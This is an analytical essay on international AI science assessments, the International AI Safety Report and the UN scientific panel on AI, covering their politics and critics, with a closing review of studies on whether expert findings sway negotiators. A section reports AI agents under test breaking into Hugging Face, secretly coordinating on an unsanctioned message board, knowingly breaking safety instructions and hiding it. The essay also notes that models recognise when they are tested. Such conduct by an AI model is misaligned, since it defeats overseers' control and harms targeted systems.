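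Still, the writers revised a politically sensitive finding three times in 21 months, which is hard to imagine if 30 delegations had to agree on each version. Even that pace may be too slow. The 2026 edition described current systems as incapable of escaping human control. Seven months later, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) reported that the conditions for loss of control had already combined in a real system, though it did not predict a severe case.

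### The United States drops out

The first full edition lists Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce among its advisers. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), lists nominees from 29 nations. The United States is the only country on the first list that is missing from the second, and China is on both.

Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put its name to the final version. That fits the November 2025 update, in which the number of countries was still 30. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. American officials may have disliked something in the text, or they may have been avoiding international commitments, as the administration was then doing in other fields.

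The remaining governments gave the report only limited backing. Each nominated an adviser, and the British and Indian ministers responsible for AI wrote forewords. None of these governments approved the findings, and the edition's disclaimer states that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

Losing American support therefore changed little in the report itself. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts. The loss matters more in a negotiation, because an American negotiator who dislikes a finding can truthfully say that the United States never accepted any of the report. In the IPCC's case, American delegates had approved the summary of the 1.5 °C report, even though the United States distanced itself from the findings.

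### What the summits and lawmakers did with it

Bengio's team delivered the interim edition in Seoul on 22 May 2024. At the same summit, ministers from more than two dozen countries signed a statement on identifying thresholds for severe risks, including models that could help terrorists obtain chemical or biological weapons and models that could evade human oversight. The scientists had found no clear biological threat from current systems and had not assessed chemical weapons, so the ministers were not simply following their findings. The ministers were thinking of future models, and governments had already named biotechnology and loss of control as concerns at Bletchley, before anyone began writing the report.

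At the Paris summit in February 2025, the French hosts gave more attention to investment and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The British government, which had commissioned the summit's main scientific document, complained that the statement included too little about national security.

The 2026 edition suited New Delhi's priorities even less. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, linked safety to inclusion and called for fair access to computing power and data. The previous edition had a section on the gap in AI research between a few countries and the rest of the world, but the new one does not. All three summits ended in non-binding texts, so there was no treaty limit or formal duty that could have incorporated the report's findings.

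Governments have mostly used the report as background. Australia's industry department, for example, has a web page that summarises the 2026 report and names the country's panel member. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written by researchers in 2025, uses the report as its starting point.

The report's most interesting link to European law is through people who worked on both, rather than through citations. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice, finished in July 2025, sets out how to meet them. Bengio chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation. Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the report's first full edition, was one of that group's vice-chairs, and Marietje Schaake, one of the report's senior advisers, chaired another group. Developers who sign the code agree to assess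 the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

The Safety Report covers mostly the same risks. But the EU had written most of them into the AI Act before the interim edition came out, so the list did not come from the report. The EU probably wanted the same experts for both jobs, much as Mediterranean governments turned to UNEP's marine scientists when they needed qualified people. The experts may well have had a large influence on the details of the code, but it's hard to separate what they learned from chairing the report from what they already thought.

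### Narrow, British and close to its subject

The most common criticism is that the report is too narrow. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), by the Dutch researcher Roel Dobbe, makes a version of this criticism from the perspective of system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between people, organisations and machines. The paper praises much of the first full edition but objects that its chapter on reducing risk concentrates on technical methods, and that reliability is not the same as safety. For example, a hospital's scheduling software could work exactly as designed and still harm patients if managers used it to overrule the nurses.

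The team addressed some of this in the 2026 edition. The 2025 chapter "Technical approaches to risk management" became "Risk management", with sections on institutional problems and on helping society absorb shocks. Dobbe was also one of the 2026 edition's informal reviewers.

In other ways the report became narrower. The 2026 edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the previous edition covered. The report explains that it focuses on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems because the uncertainty is greatest there, and because other bodies, including the UN Panel, can deal with the rest. This is a sensible division of labour, but a government that sees discrimination as the main problem will find little about it in the report.

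A second objection is that the report is British. The British government chose the chair, and countries got seats on the panel because Britain had invited them to Bletchley. Only three African countries, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, have had a seat. More than 150 UN members have never had a nominee.

The standard reply is that Britain guaranteed the scientists complete independence. Bengio has publicly thanked the government for agreeing to this, and nothing in the editions shows that ministers interfered. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute and announced that it would no longer focus on bias. A year later the report, whose secretariat the institute helps to run, dropped its section on bias. The coincidence looks awkward. The consultation the report describes and the UN's plans are enough to explain the change, but people who already distrust the arrangement are unlikely to find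 that convincing.

The third concern is that the people assessing the field also belong to it. Bengio kept company representatives out of the interim edition to avoid conflicts of interest. But companies hold much of the evidence, and they have reviewed drafts since the January 2025 edition. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, was among the reviewers for that edition, but the 2026 list includes no major Chinese AI developer. Bengio has the final say over the report, which is supposed to be neutral on policy, but he also supports a ban on some kinds of AI and leads LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build AI that is safe by design.

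The report has some safeguards. An asterisk in the reference list marks work that an AI company published, and preprints with at least half their authors working for one. The contributors include Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, well-known critics of claims that AI could bring catastrophe. The rules require openness about contributors' interests but include nothing like the IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy, which would be easy to copy. That policy doesn't cover strong opinions, so it would not settle the question of the chair's public views, but an IPCC chair has much less control over the text than this report's chair does.

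### Where the report will live

Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat had to explore how the work might continue after the first report. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* page, Britain will provide the secretariat until governments agree on a long-term international home. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have agreed on one.

The 2026 edition informally settled the report's relationship with the UN Panel by narrowing its focus to risks from the most capable systems. The UN Panel also covers the benefits of AI and its effects on economies, culture and rights. Pouget and colleagues had proposed a similar split in 2024. Bengio also co-chairs the UN Panel, which should make duplication easier to avoid but gives one scientist a leading role in both main international assessments of AI.

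## The UN scientific panel on AI: mandate, first reports and reception

The UN Panel answers to many more governments than the Safety Report does. The General Assembly's 193 members created it, appointed its 40 experts and chose the meeting where they report each year. Governments can't approve or edit its reports. In 2025 they argued for months about how much influence they should have, and settled the dispute partly by leaving out contested points.

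### From two committees to one panel

In September 2024, world leaders promised a scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue in the UN's Global Digital Compact. That November the President of the General Assembly asked Costa Rica and Spain to lead the talks on the details, according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The UN's calendar of the negotiation, *AI Panel and Dialogue*, shows that consultations began on 17 January 2025. On 19 March the two countries issued a "zero draft", or first full text, and by 12 May delegations were on their fifth reading of it.

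Under the zero draft, the Secretary-General would have appointed an Expert Committee of 20 and the General Assembly would have elected an Advisory Committee of 40, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* by CADE, a project that follows digital policy for civil society groups. The experts would have overseen the outputs, but the elected committee would have given governments a permanent place in the panel's structure. Researchers at Oxford proposed a council of 40 states in *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025).

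Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke, the developing countries' former negotiator, describes the main dispute. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating its experts. Western governments, probably with the IPCC in mind, "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. But the developing countries also had a point, because most leading AI researchers work in rich countries, and a panel chosen purely on reputation would have come mostly from those countries.

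The drafts show how negotiators moved towards a compromise:

| Text | Structure | Who would choose the members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero draft, 19 March 2025 | 20 experts and 40 advisers | The Secretary-General appoints the experts, and the General Assembly elects the advisers |
| First revision, 15 May | One panel of 40 | A committee of 20, half elected by states and half appointed by the Secretary-General |
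| Second revision, 4 June | One panel of 40 | The General Assembly, from a list of 40 drawn up by the Secretary-General |
| Resolution, 26 August | One panel of 40 | The same, with at most two members of any nationality or affiliation |

The first revision still had a "Plenary on AI" that would elect half of the selection committee, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*. Negotiators dropped both the plenary and the committee in the second revision. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* noted that this text had fewer details about almost everything.

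Smaller changes in wording also mattered. The United Nations' June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning*, only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. By the fourth revision, issued in July, disclosure was compulsory. The June draft gave the General Assembly one session a year with the UN Panel, and the July draft allowed two. Under the June draft, the Secretary-General also had to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees. That phrase was gone by July but returned in the final text, alongside the limit on nationality. Somebody evidently insisted on restoring it in the last weeks, which gave developing countries part of what they had asked for.

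The ban on military subjects also grew in stages. The Global Digital Compact covered only non-military matters. In late June the negotiators added that their own resolution did not cover military AI, and in July they extended the limit to everything the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue do. The limit is in the preamble rather than among the numbered decisions, but nobody has treated it as optional. It may be hard to apply, because the UN Panel can clearly study how criminals use an AI model to break into a bank, but presumably not how soldiers use the same model against a power grid.

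Negotiators also narrowed the panel's scientific task. The zero draft, as reproduced in the International Chamber of Commerce's comments (ICC, 2025), requested assessments of AI's "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts", including model biases. The final text drops capabilities from that list and limits members to synthesising and analysing existing research. They can't run their own tests of models, and companies aren't obliged to answer their questions.

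The General Assembly adopted the result without a vote on 26 August 2025 as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The United States did not ask for a vote then.

### What governments left out

Oweke writes that governments adopted a vague resolution out of "political expediency" because they could not agree on detailed principles for the UN Panel. The biggest omission is rules of procedure. At the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. Resolution 79/325 does not create a plenary or specify who should write such rules instead. It also does not specify how members should settle disagreements, whether outsiders must review drafts, who reads the conflict-of-interest declarations, or what happens if one reveals a problem.

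Governments do not approve the panel's reports, but this is partly an omission. The resolution includes no step at which governments could edit the reports, and no clause forbids them to do so. This has protected the members so far, but their right to publish without government edits would be harder to take away if states had written it down.

Governments were also vague about money. The Secretary-General must find staff "within existing resources", and states, companies and foundations may make voluntary contributions, which must be made public. The UN has few spare resources, and on the morning he launched the first report, António Guterres, the Secretary-General, described the organisation as "hamstrung" by members that don't pay their dues on time.

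### The vote on the forty

Secretary-General Guterres's open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025 and drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the UN Panel. He chose 40 people from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. Nineteen are women. Most members are computer scientists, but the panel also includes doctors, economists, a philosopher and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate. The members elected her co-chair with Bengio on 3 March 2026.

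Because the Assembly received a single list, governments could accept or reject it but could not easily remove a name. On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports 117 votes in favour and two against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. About 70 states did not vote.

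The American delegate called the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and competence, and wanted the organisation to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. The delegate also objected to attempts to "regulate or stifle" a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so the American objection was less to its powers than to the UN as a place to discuss AI, and changing the Panel's membership or method would not have satisfied it.

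Ukraine supported the UN Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. Its delegate said the person had close links to Russian institutions, including a senior role at a large state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine could only abstain on all 40 members, whereas a rule letting states reject individuals would have allowed it to force a debate about one.

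Britain voted in favour but asked the new members to agree among themselves how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. The resolution had left these matters open, and governments had failed to settle them the previous summer. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" for the UN Panel, and Iran said that developing countries' voices must be heard. Mexico regretted that anyone had requested a vote on the list as a whole.

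### The preliminary report

The members published their first assessment on 1 July 2026, four months after their first meeting. Ressa told reporters that they had written it in about a month and a half, according to an automatic UN transcript of the launch. They called it preliminary for that reason. It covers seven areas, from AI science and the economy to human rights, children's safety and governance. As the mandate requires, the members did no new experiments. Most of the statistics run to May.

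The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) makes roughly three large claims. The first is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that the Safety Report also follows, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The Humanity's Last Exam figure was soon out of date, as Anthropic reported in November that its model Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74% using tools.

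Measurement is the weak point. Developers design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Models can memorise the answers to public tests, and some appear to recognise when they are being tested, which the Safety Report had also noted. The members contrast this with medicines and aircraft, which outsiders check. Without such checks for AI, they write, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

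The panel also found that AI development is concentrated. In 2025 American institutions produced 59 notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies produced 91% of notable models. The members argue that this creates a divide in influence as well as access. A country may have many chatbot users and still be unable to inspect the systems, adapt them fully or help write the standards for them. The members cite a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance.

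Finally, the members find that AI's benefits depend heavily on the conditions in which it is used. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic eye disease, and it saved thousands from preventable blindness because a care network already existed to treat them. Effects on employment also vary by country. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. This comparison is useful to ministries because it suggests that institutions make a difference and that a forecast from one country may not hold in another.

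The emphasis on capacity matches what China and the developing countries had asked for in February. This is weak evidence that those countries steered the members, because capacity-building was already in the resolution, and scientists from Burkina Faso or Uganda would know that computing power is scarce without diplomats telling them.

#### Relevant to policy, but how far from prescribing it?

At the launch, reporters pressed the co-chairs to say what governments should do. One pointed out that the American government had just forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and had restored them only the night before. The reporter asked why the UN Panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that the panel's members do not make recommendations, and Ressa said this was why the facts were usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

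In places the members do lay out options in the neutral form that negotiators need. One table compares four ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open, by how much control outsiders gain and how far the developer can still prevent misuse. A closed model gives outsiders no control and the developer the most power to prevent misuse, though the members call that power insufficient. Open releases give outsiders more control and the developer less power to prevent misuse. A delegation could use that table in negotiations about open models without adopting anybody's policy.

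Elsewhere the report separates findings from recommendations less clearly. The members write that "proactive investment is needed" in neglected languages and that a global fund proposed by Guterres may help. Ressa told reporters that the strongest directional claim in the report was that governance should shift urgently from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. That is a recommendation, even if a reasonable one. Guterres went further at the same briefing and told governments not to wait, so the head of the UN had attached a policy to the science before most newspapers reported it.

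The members also say they start from the premise that the United Nations is the foremost global forum for risks that cross borders on this scale, a premise the United States had rejected in February. The statement is odd in a document with a strictly scientific mandate, and the members could have left it out without weakening any finding.

### How forty people agreed

As the members describe it, the panel's mandate includes documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. In the report they handle disagreement mostly with a disclaimer, which presents the text as a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. Ressa described stronger agreement to reporters. She said that with 40 scientists from different backgrounds "you build toward the center", and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. In her account, the report contains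 "the minimum we all agree on", so members may be more concerned than it suggests.

These two descriptions seem slightly inconsistent, since the disclaimer would have been unnecessary if every member had accepted every finding. Probably the members accepted the report as a whole but some disliked parts of it, and a reader can't tell which parts or how many members. A minister who wants to dismiss the passage on loss of control can say that some of the UN's own experts may not believe it, and nobody outside the UN Panel can prove otherwise. The Safety Report at least prints dissents, and the IPCC grades its confidence in each finding.

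Seeking agreement near the centre of members' views probably also leads a panel to understate rare and severe risks, because members who think a disaster unlikely but possible have to persuade those who think it fanciful. The UN Panel's experience suggests that experts alone can produce some of the caution that critics of the IPCC blame on government approval.

The most important disagreement among AI researchers is about how fast AI will progress from here. Bengio told reporters that some expect progress to level off and others expect it to speed up as AI does more of the research. He said there was no evidence of a plateau yet, but that nobody knew what would happen. The panel's members mostly handle this disagreement by making conditional statements, such as that AI agents will soon complete programming tasks that take people days or weeks if current rates continue. Governments would learn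 more from a few named scenarios, each with the number of members who find it plausible.

### A test of speed: the Hugging Face brief

Between annual reports, the members may issue "thematic briefs" on subjects they choose. The first dealt with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing models. The UN Panel released the brief on 21 September, the day before world leaders began their speeches at the General Assembly.

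The brief therefore took between 52 and 82 days, depending on when in July one starts counting. OpenAI has dated one related episode, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, to 19 July, 64 days before the brief. Even 82 days is very quick for the UN. The ozone treaty's panels often get a year to answer a question, and the IPCC took almost three years to produce its report on 1.5 °C.

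METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already published an investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Because the UN Panel can only assess existing research, it will always need an organisation like METR to investigate first, and a company like OpenAI to give that organisation access. The Panel's 40 government-appointed members could add their interpretation for foreign ministries that don't read evaluators' reports.

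The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) gives two interpretations of the break-in. The "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that present training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Better network security would address the first problem, but it would do little about agents that understand the safeguards and plan around them. Considering both interpretations is fair to the evidence, although the release gives most of its space to the second.

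The members also suggest that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company could spread across borders. Collective security is the Security Council's responsibility, so this suggestion brings the UN Panel close to the limit of its non-military mandate. The members reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity use incident reports, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards, and doubted that these measures would be enough for more capable agents.

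The members gave up some scrutiny to publish quickly. They issued the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. A mistake in a document about a named company, released while presidents were in town, would have done lasting damage. Marking each statement as either established by the investigators or inferred by the members could reduce that risk. According to the release, the members did separate what the incident showed from what might happen later.

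AI was already a dominant subject that week. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, more than raised climate change or human rights. Five had raised it four years earlier. The brief can't have caused much of this, since leaders' offices write their speeches in advance and the break-in had been news for weeks. But the members timed its release well, and few assessment bodies have published so close to both the event and the audience.

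### Geneva in July, New York in November

The Global Dialogue is supposed to turn the UN Panel's evidence into discussion among governments. The resolution allows it up to two days a year, attached to another conference, to exchange views and good practice. It can't adopt rules, and its result is a non-binding summary that two co-chairs draft, in this case the representatives of El Salvador and Estonia. Bengio was too hopeful when he described it to reporters as a body with a political mandate to find convergence, as was Ressa when she said that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva".

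The timing also limited the report's influence. Governments received it on Wednesday 1 July, and the meeting opened on Monday 6 July, which left ministries two full working days to read it, brief their ministers and change their positions. The organisers had already collected written submissions and chosen the themes, so even a delegation that found the report persuasive could do little in Geneva except praise it. The panel could help the next meeting a good deal by finishing its report two months earlier, which the lighter workload of a second edition might allow.

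The clearest reaction from governments since then came in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. In late November it voted 79 to 57 to approve a draft resolution from Russia that would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and that also deals with support for the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN's press release, reports 47 abstentions, while *Российская резолюция об искусственном интеллекте одобрена во Втором комитете Генассамблеи ООН* (2026), from the Russian online newspaper Век, reports 42. The UN's figure is more plausible because it brings the total to 183 states, about the same as in other votes at that session.

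Many of the 57 governments that voted against the draft had welcomed the appointments to the UN Panel in February, and they objected to the draft's text and timing, not to the Panel. Ireland's delegate complained on the EU's behalf that the text strayed from a previous commitment, and that it tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote showed a lack of consensus. The United States thought the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches.

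Supporters also had differing views. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and its rules. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to attend the second Global Dialogue properly. Funding could resolve this objection, and the 2025 resolution had already encouraged donors to pay for travel.

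The draft still needs the approval of the full General Assembly, which usually votes on the committee's texts in December and does not appear to have done so yet. Even if it passes, it will be poor evidence of policy uptake, because the argument was about who should steer the UN's work on AI. Neither side disputed any finding in the UN Panel's two publications, or seems to have needed one to make its case. Fifteen months after a resolution that nobody voted against, UN members could not agree without a vote on a text that mostly affirmed the UN's own role.

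### The critics and the UN Panel's answers

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of it. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the report does not establish the members' independence from industry or from states. They object that the public has to take this independence on trust, but do not accuse anyone of bias. Dignum also has an interest to declare, having sat on the advisory body that recommended creating such a panel.

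#### Interests and money

The resolution requires candidates to disclose all conflicts of interest at nomination and afterwards. When questioned about impartiality, the UN says that members do this. But the report doesn't include the declarations, and outsiders can't assess conflicts disclosed only to an unnamed official. Tucker and colleagues point out that the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. The UN Panel has not shown that it has either a public database or a review committee.

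The panel's report names its donors, which are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but gives no amounts or conditions. That may satisfy the resolution, which requires only that contributions be public. However, a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries is relying on three rich governments and a private fund whose wealth came from technology. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool, so that no government's money pays for a particular output. This would cost little to arrange, and it is hard to think of a good argument against it.

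#### Members from technology firms

According to Oweke, four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, some of which critics have accused of suppressing unwelcome research. The resolution allows this, although their presence looks like a failure because governments had agreed more readily on independence from the industry than on anything else. The rules bar UN employees from membership but not employees of Google or Microsoft, and they limit any one employer to two seats.

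There is a case for including industry members. The ozone treaty's technology panel showed that engineers from industry know things academics don't, and the same is probably true of AI. Four members out of 40 can't control a text that aims for the middle ground, though they could weaken a finding about their employers. The ozone panel has rules for excluding members with such a conflict. If the UN Panel has any, it hasn't published them. The question became pressing in September, when the Panel's brief covered the conduct of a single American developer whose competitors employ some of the members.

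#### Developers' evidence and the choice of subjects

Tucker and colleagues also find it inconsistent for the panel to warn that companies assess their own products and then rely on benchmark scores and forecasts from companies or people close to them. This criticism is partly unfair, because the chart of test scores uses data from Epoch AI, a research group outside the companies, and the members can't commission tests themselves. But they could have told readers which findings rest on a developer's own claims, as the Safety Report does with asterisks in its reference list. At the launch, Ressa said the real remedy was to let official statisticians and independent evaluators see how people use AI systems, with privacy protected. The mandate gives the members no power to obtain this access.

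The critics also complain that the report emphasizes the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk, reflects the interests of the panel's best-known members, and gives little attention to the everyday harms of existing systems. The report's contents do not support this very well. Of the eight headline findings, four concern concentration, inequality or the conditions that make AI useful, two cover human rights and the erosion of a shared reality, and only two are mainly about advanced systems. The first thematic brief does fit the critics' description, although Ressa said members had also discussed a brief on children.

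Critics have a stronger case when they say that nobody has explained how the panel's members choose which issues to assess. The report says only that it focuses on "some of the most pressing" issues. Because the UN Panel decides what to assess, it has more control over its agenda than the IPCC, whose assessments follow an outline that governments approve. A paragraph on how members ranked the candidate issues would have removed most of the suspicion about their choices.

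#### The secretariat

Governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. Oweke explains that UN agencies compete for mandates and donors, so states preferred to draw on all the agencies that work on AI and to confine the UN to administration and logistics. In practice, the office's head, Amandeep Gill, coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies. Tucker and colleagues object that the office has its own policy mandate, and they want a firewall between it and the scientists.

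The UN has replied that the secretariat "does not direct the Panel's scientific work" and that the findings are not subject to UN review or approval. This clearly answers critics' worry that governments or officials might filter the text, and nothing published so far contradicts it. But the reply also says that the secretariat provides "other substantive support" when members ask for it, which goes beyond the administrative role that states had in mind. With 40 unpaid or part-time experts writing a report in six weeks, whoever prepares the first drafts and literature searches can have considerable influence on it. The UN could address most of this concern by publishing who did what.

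### The next report and the review

The UN Panel has promised its next annual report in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, according to its page on the *Preliminary Report*. Its members will have had a year to prepare it instead of six weeks. They will therefore no longer have their best excuse for the missing procedures, which Britain requested before the first meeting and Tucker and colleagues were still requesting in July.

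The second Global Dialogue also has a political task that the first did not. Its co-chairs are to hold intergovernmental consultations to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance. The July 2025 draft called for a full negotiation ending in a declaration, but CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* records that states adopted this weaker version. The consultations are still the first point at which a finding by the UN Panel could enter a text that governments have to agree on. If the Panel again publishes its report days before the meeting, there will be little time to digest it.

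The understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may decide whether the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue continue, and on what terms. The June 2025 draft said that the review "shall" cover them, but the final text says that the Assembly "may" consider the question, so a government that wants changes will have to ask for them. Developing countries could propose a plenary again. Western states resisted the idea in 2025 but may find it harder to refuse if the Panel's members have still not published rules of their own.

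The Assembly takes such decisions by majority when consensus fails, so the United States can't end the UN Panel alone. It could do more harm by persuading American companies and researchers not to cooperate. The present members' terms last until 11 February 2029, so any new mandate would come more than a year before they end.

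## Studies of whether expert findings move negotiators

It is hard to isolate the effect of an expert report because so much else changes during treaty negotiations. Researchers have tried to get around this by testing negotiators directly, running simplified negotiations in a laboratory, and comparing large numbers of agreements.

### Showing negotiators a forecast

*COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews with 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the Paris climate conference in December 2015. More than half were active negotiators, and eight led their delegations. Interviewers first asked them to estimate the probability that warming by 2100 would be below 2 °C, 2–3 °C, 3–4 °C or above 4 °C if countries kept the pledges they had made for the conference. The median probability for staying below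 2 °C was 8%, although the Paris Agreement aims to keep warming well below 2 °C.

The interviewers then showed each person what 30 climate models predicted if global emissions stayed roughly constant through the century, and asked for the four probabilities again. Each person saw one of three charts, chosen at random. The simplest had a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. The second added a dot for each model outside the box, and the third had a dot for every model.

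About 19% of the policymakers adopted the model forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, mostly not far, and 18% changed none of their answers. Bosetti and colleagues found that the average distance between a person's four probabilities and the forecast fell from 0.41 to 0.32, or by about a fifth. The new answers were closer to people's original beliefs than to the forecast. Negotiators ended up further from the forecast than the other policymakers did.

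The team repeated the experiment with European business students who were preparing to play countries in a mock climate negotiation. The paper reports 140 students in its main text but 113 in its methods section. The students started with similar beliefs to the policymakers but moved further toward the forecast, and a quarter adopted it almost exactly. Seeing a chart with a dot for every model made no difference to the students, but it moved policymakers closer to the forecast, except in the range above 4 °C. The IPCC already uses such charts in places, and using them more widely would be an easy improvement.

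Policymakers may have changed their answers less because they were more confident in their first ones, rating their confidence at a median of 5 out of 7, compared with 4 for the students. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to give an answer that differed from their country's position. Some of the resistance could have been reasonable, though. Unlike the first question, the second specified a path for future emissions, and policymakers who thought that path unrealistic may have let their doubt affect their second answer.

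Even a delegate who completely believes a forecast may have instructions to ignore it, so interview answers don't necessarily match negotiating positions. The experiment also didn't track what participants did when they returned to the talks. It does show that seeing a good summary once has a small effect on people who already hold a view. This is a reason to involve governments earlier, as the IPCC does when it asks them to settle the outline and comment on drafts.

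### A game with an unknown danger point

Negotiators who accept the science may still fail to act on it, because each country gains by leaving the work to others. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg have studied this with games in which a group must pool money to avoid a shared loss. The first of these studies, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), found that groups usually cooperated when they knew how much they had to raise. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation, which collapsed when groups were unsure how much money would prevent the loss.

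A second experiment, with 500 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, shows why. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) put the students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

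When the group knew that it needed 150 chips, the sensible plan was for everyone to buy 15. Each member would then finish with €32.50, including a fixed €20 that nobody could spend on chips. If nobody bought any, each would finish with €16. Members first announced a target and a pledge, both nonbinding, then all chose their contributions at the same time.

The other groups knew only that the number lay in a range, with every value equally likely. The average was 150 in each case.

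| Chips needed | What one more chip saves its buyer, on average | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | €15 if it completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None | 18% |

Each expensive chip costs its buyer a net €0.95, because €0.05 comes back. If the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, a player who buys 14 instead of 15 saves €0.95 and loses €15. Nobody gains by cheating as long as everyone expects the others to do their part. Barrett's earlier theoretical paper, *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, described this as nature itself enforcing the agreement.

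If the number could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. The group as a whole would gain €2 from the chip, but no single player receives enough of this to justify the price, so each does better by not buying it.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not weaken the reason to cooperate. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who withholds the last chip needed to prevent it still triggers all of it.

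Cooperation should therefore hold only if the range is narrower than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, which here is €15 divided by €0.95, or about 16 chips. The results fit this closely. Six of the 145–155 groups were not certain to avoid the loss, but each still had at least a 30% chance of doing so. None of the 140–160 groups avoided it.

This is discouraging for scientists, because better research may have no visible effect for a long time. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removed four-fifths of the uncertainty, yet no group was safe. Barrett told Climate Central, an American climate news organisation, that scientists could never reduce the uncertainty about dangerous climate change to near zero.

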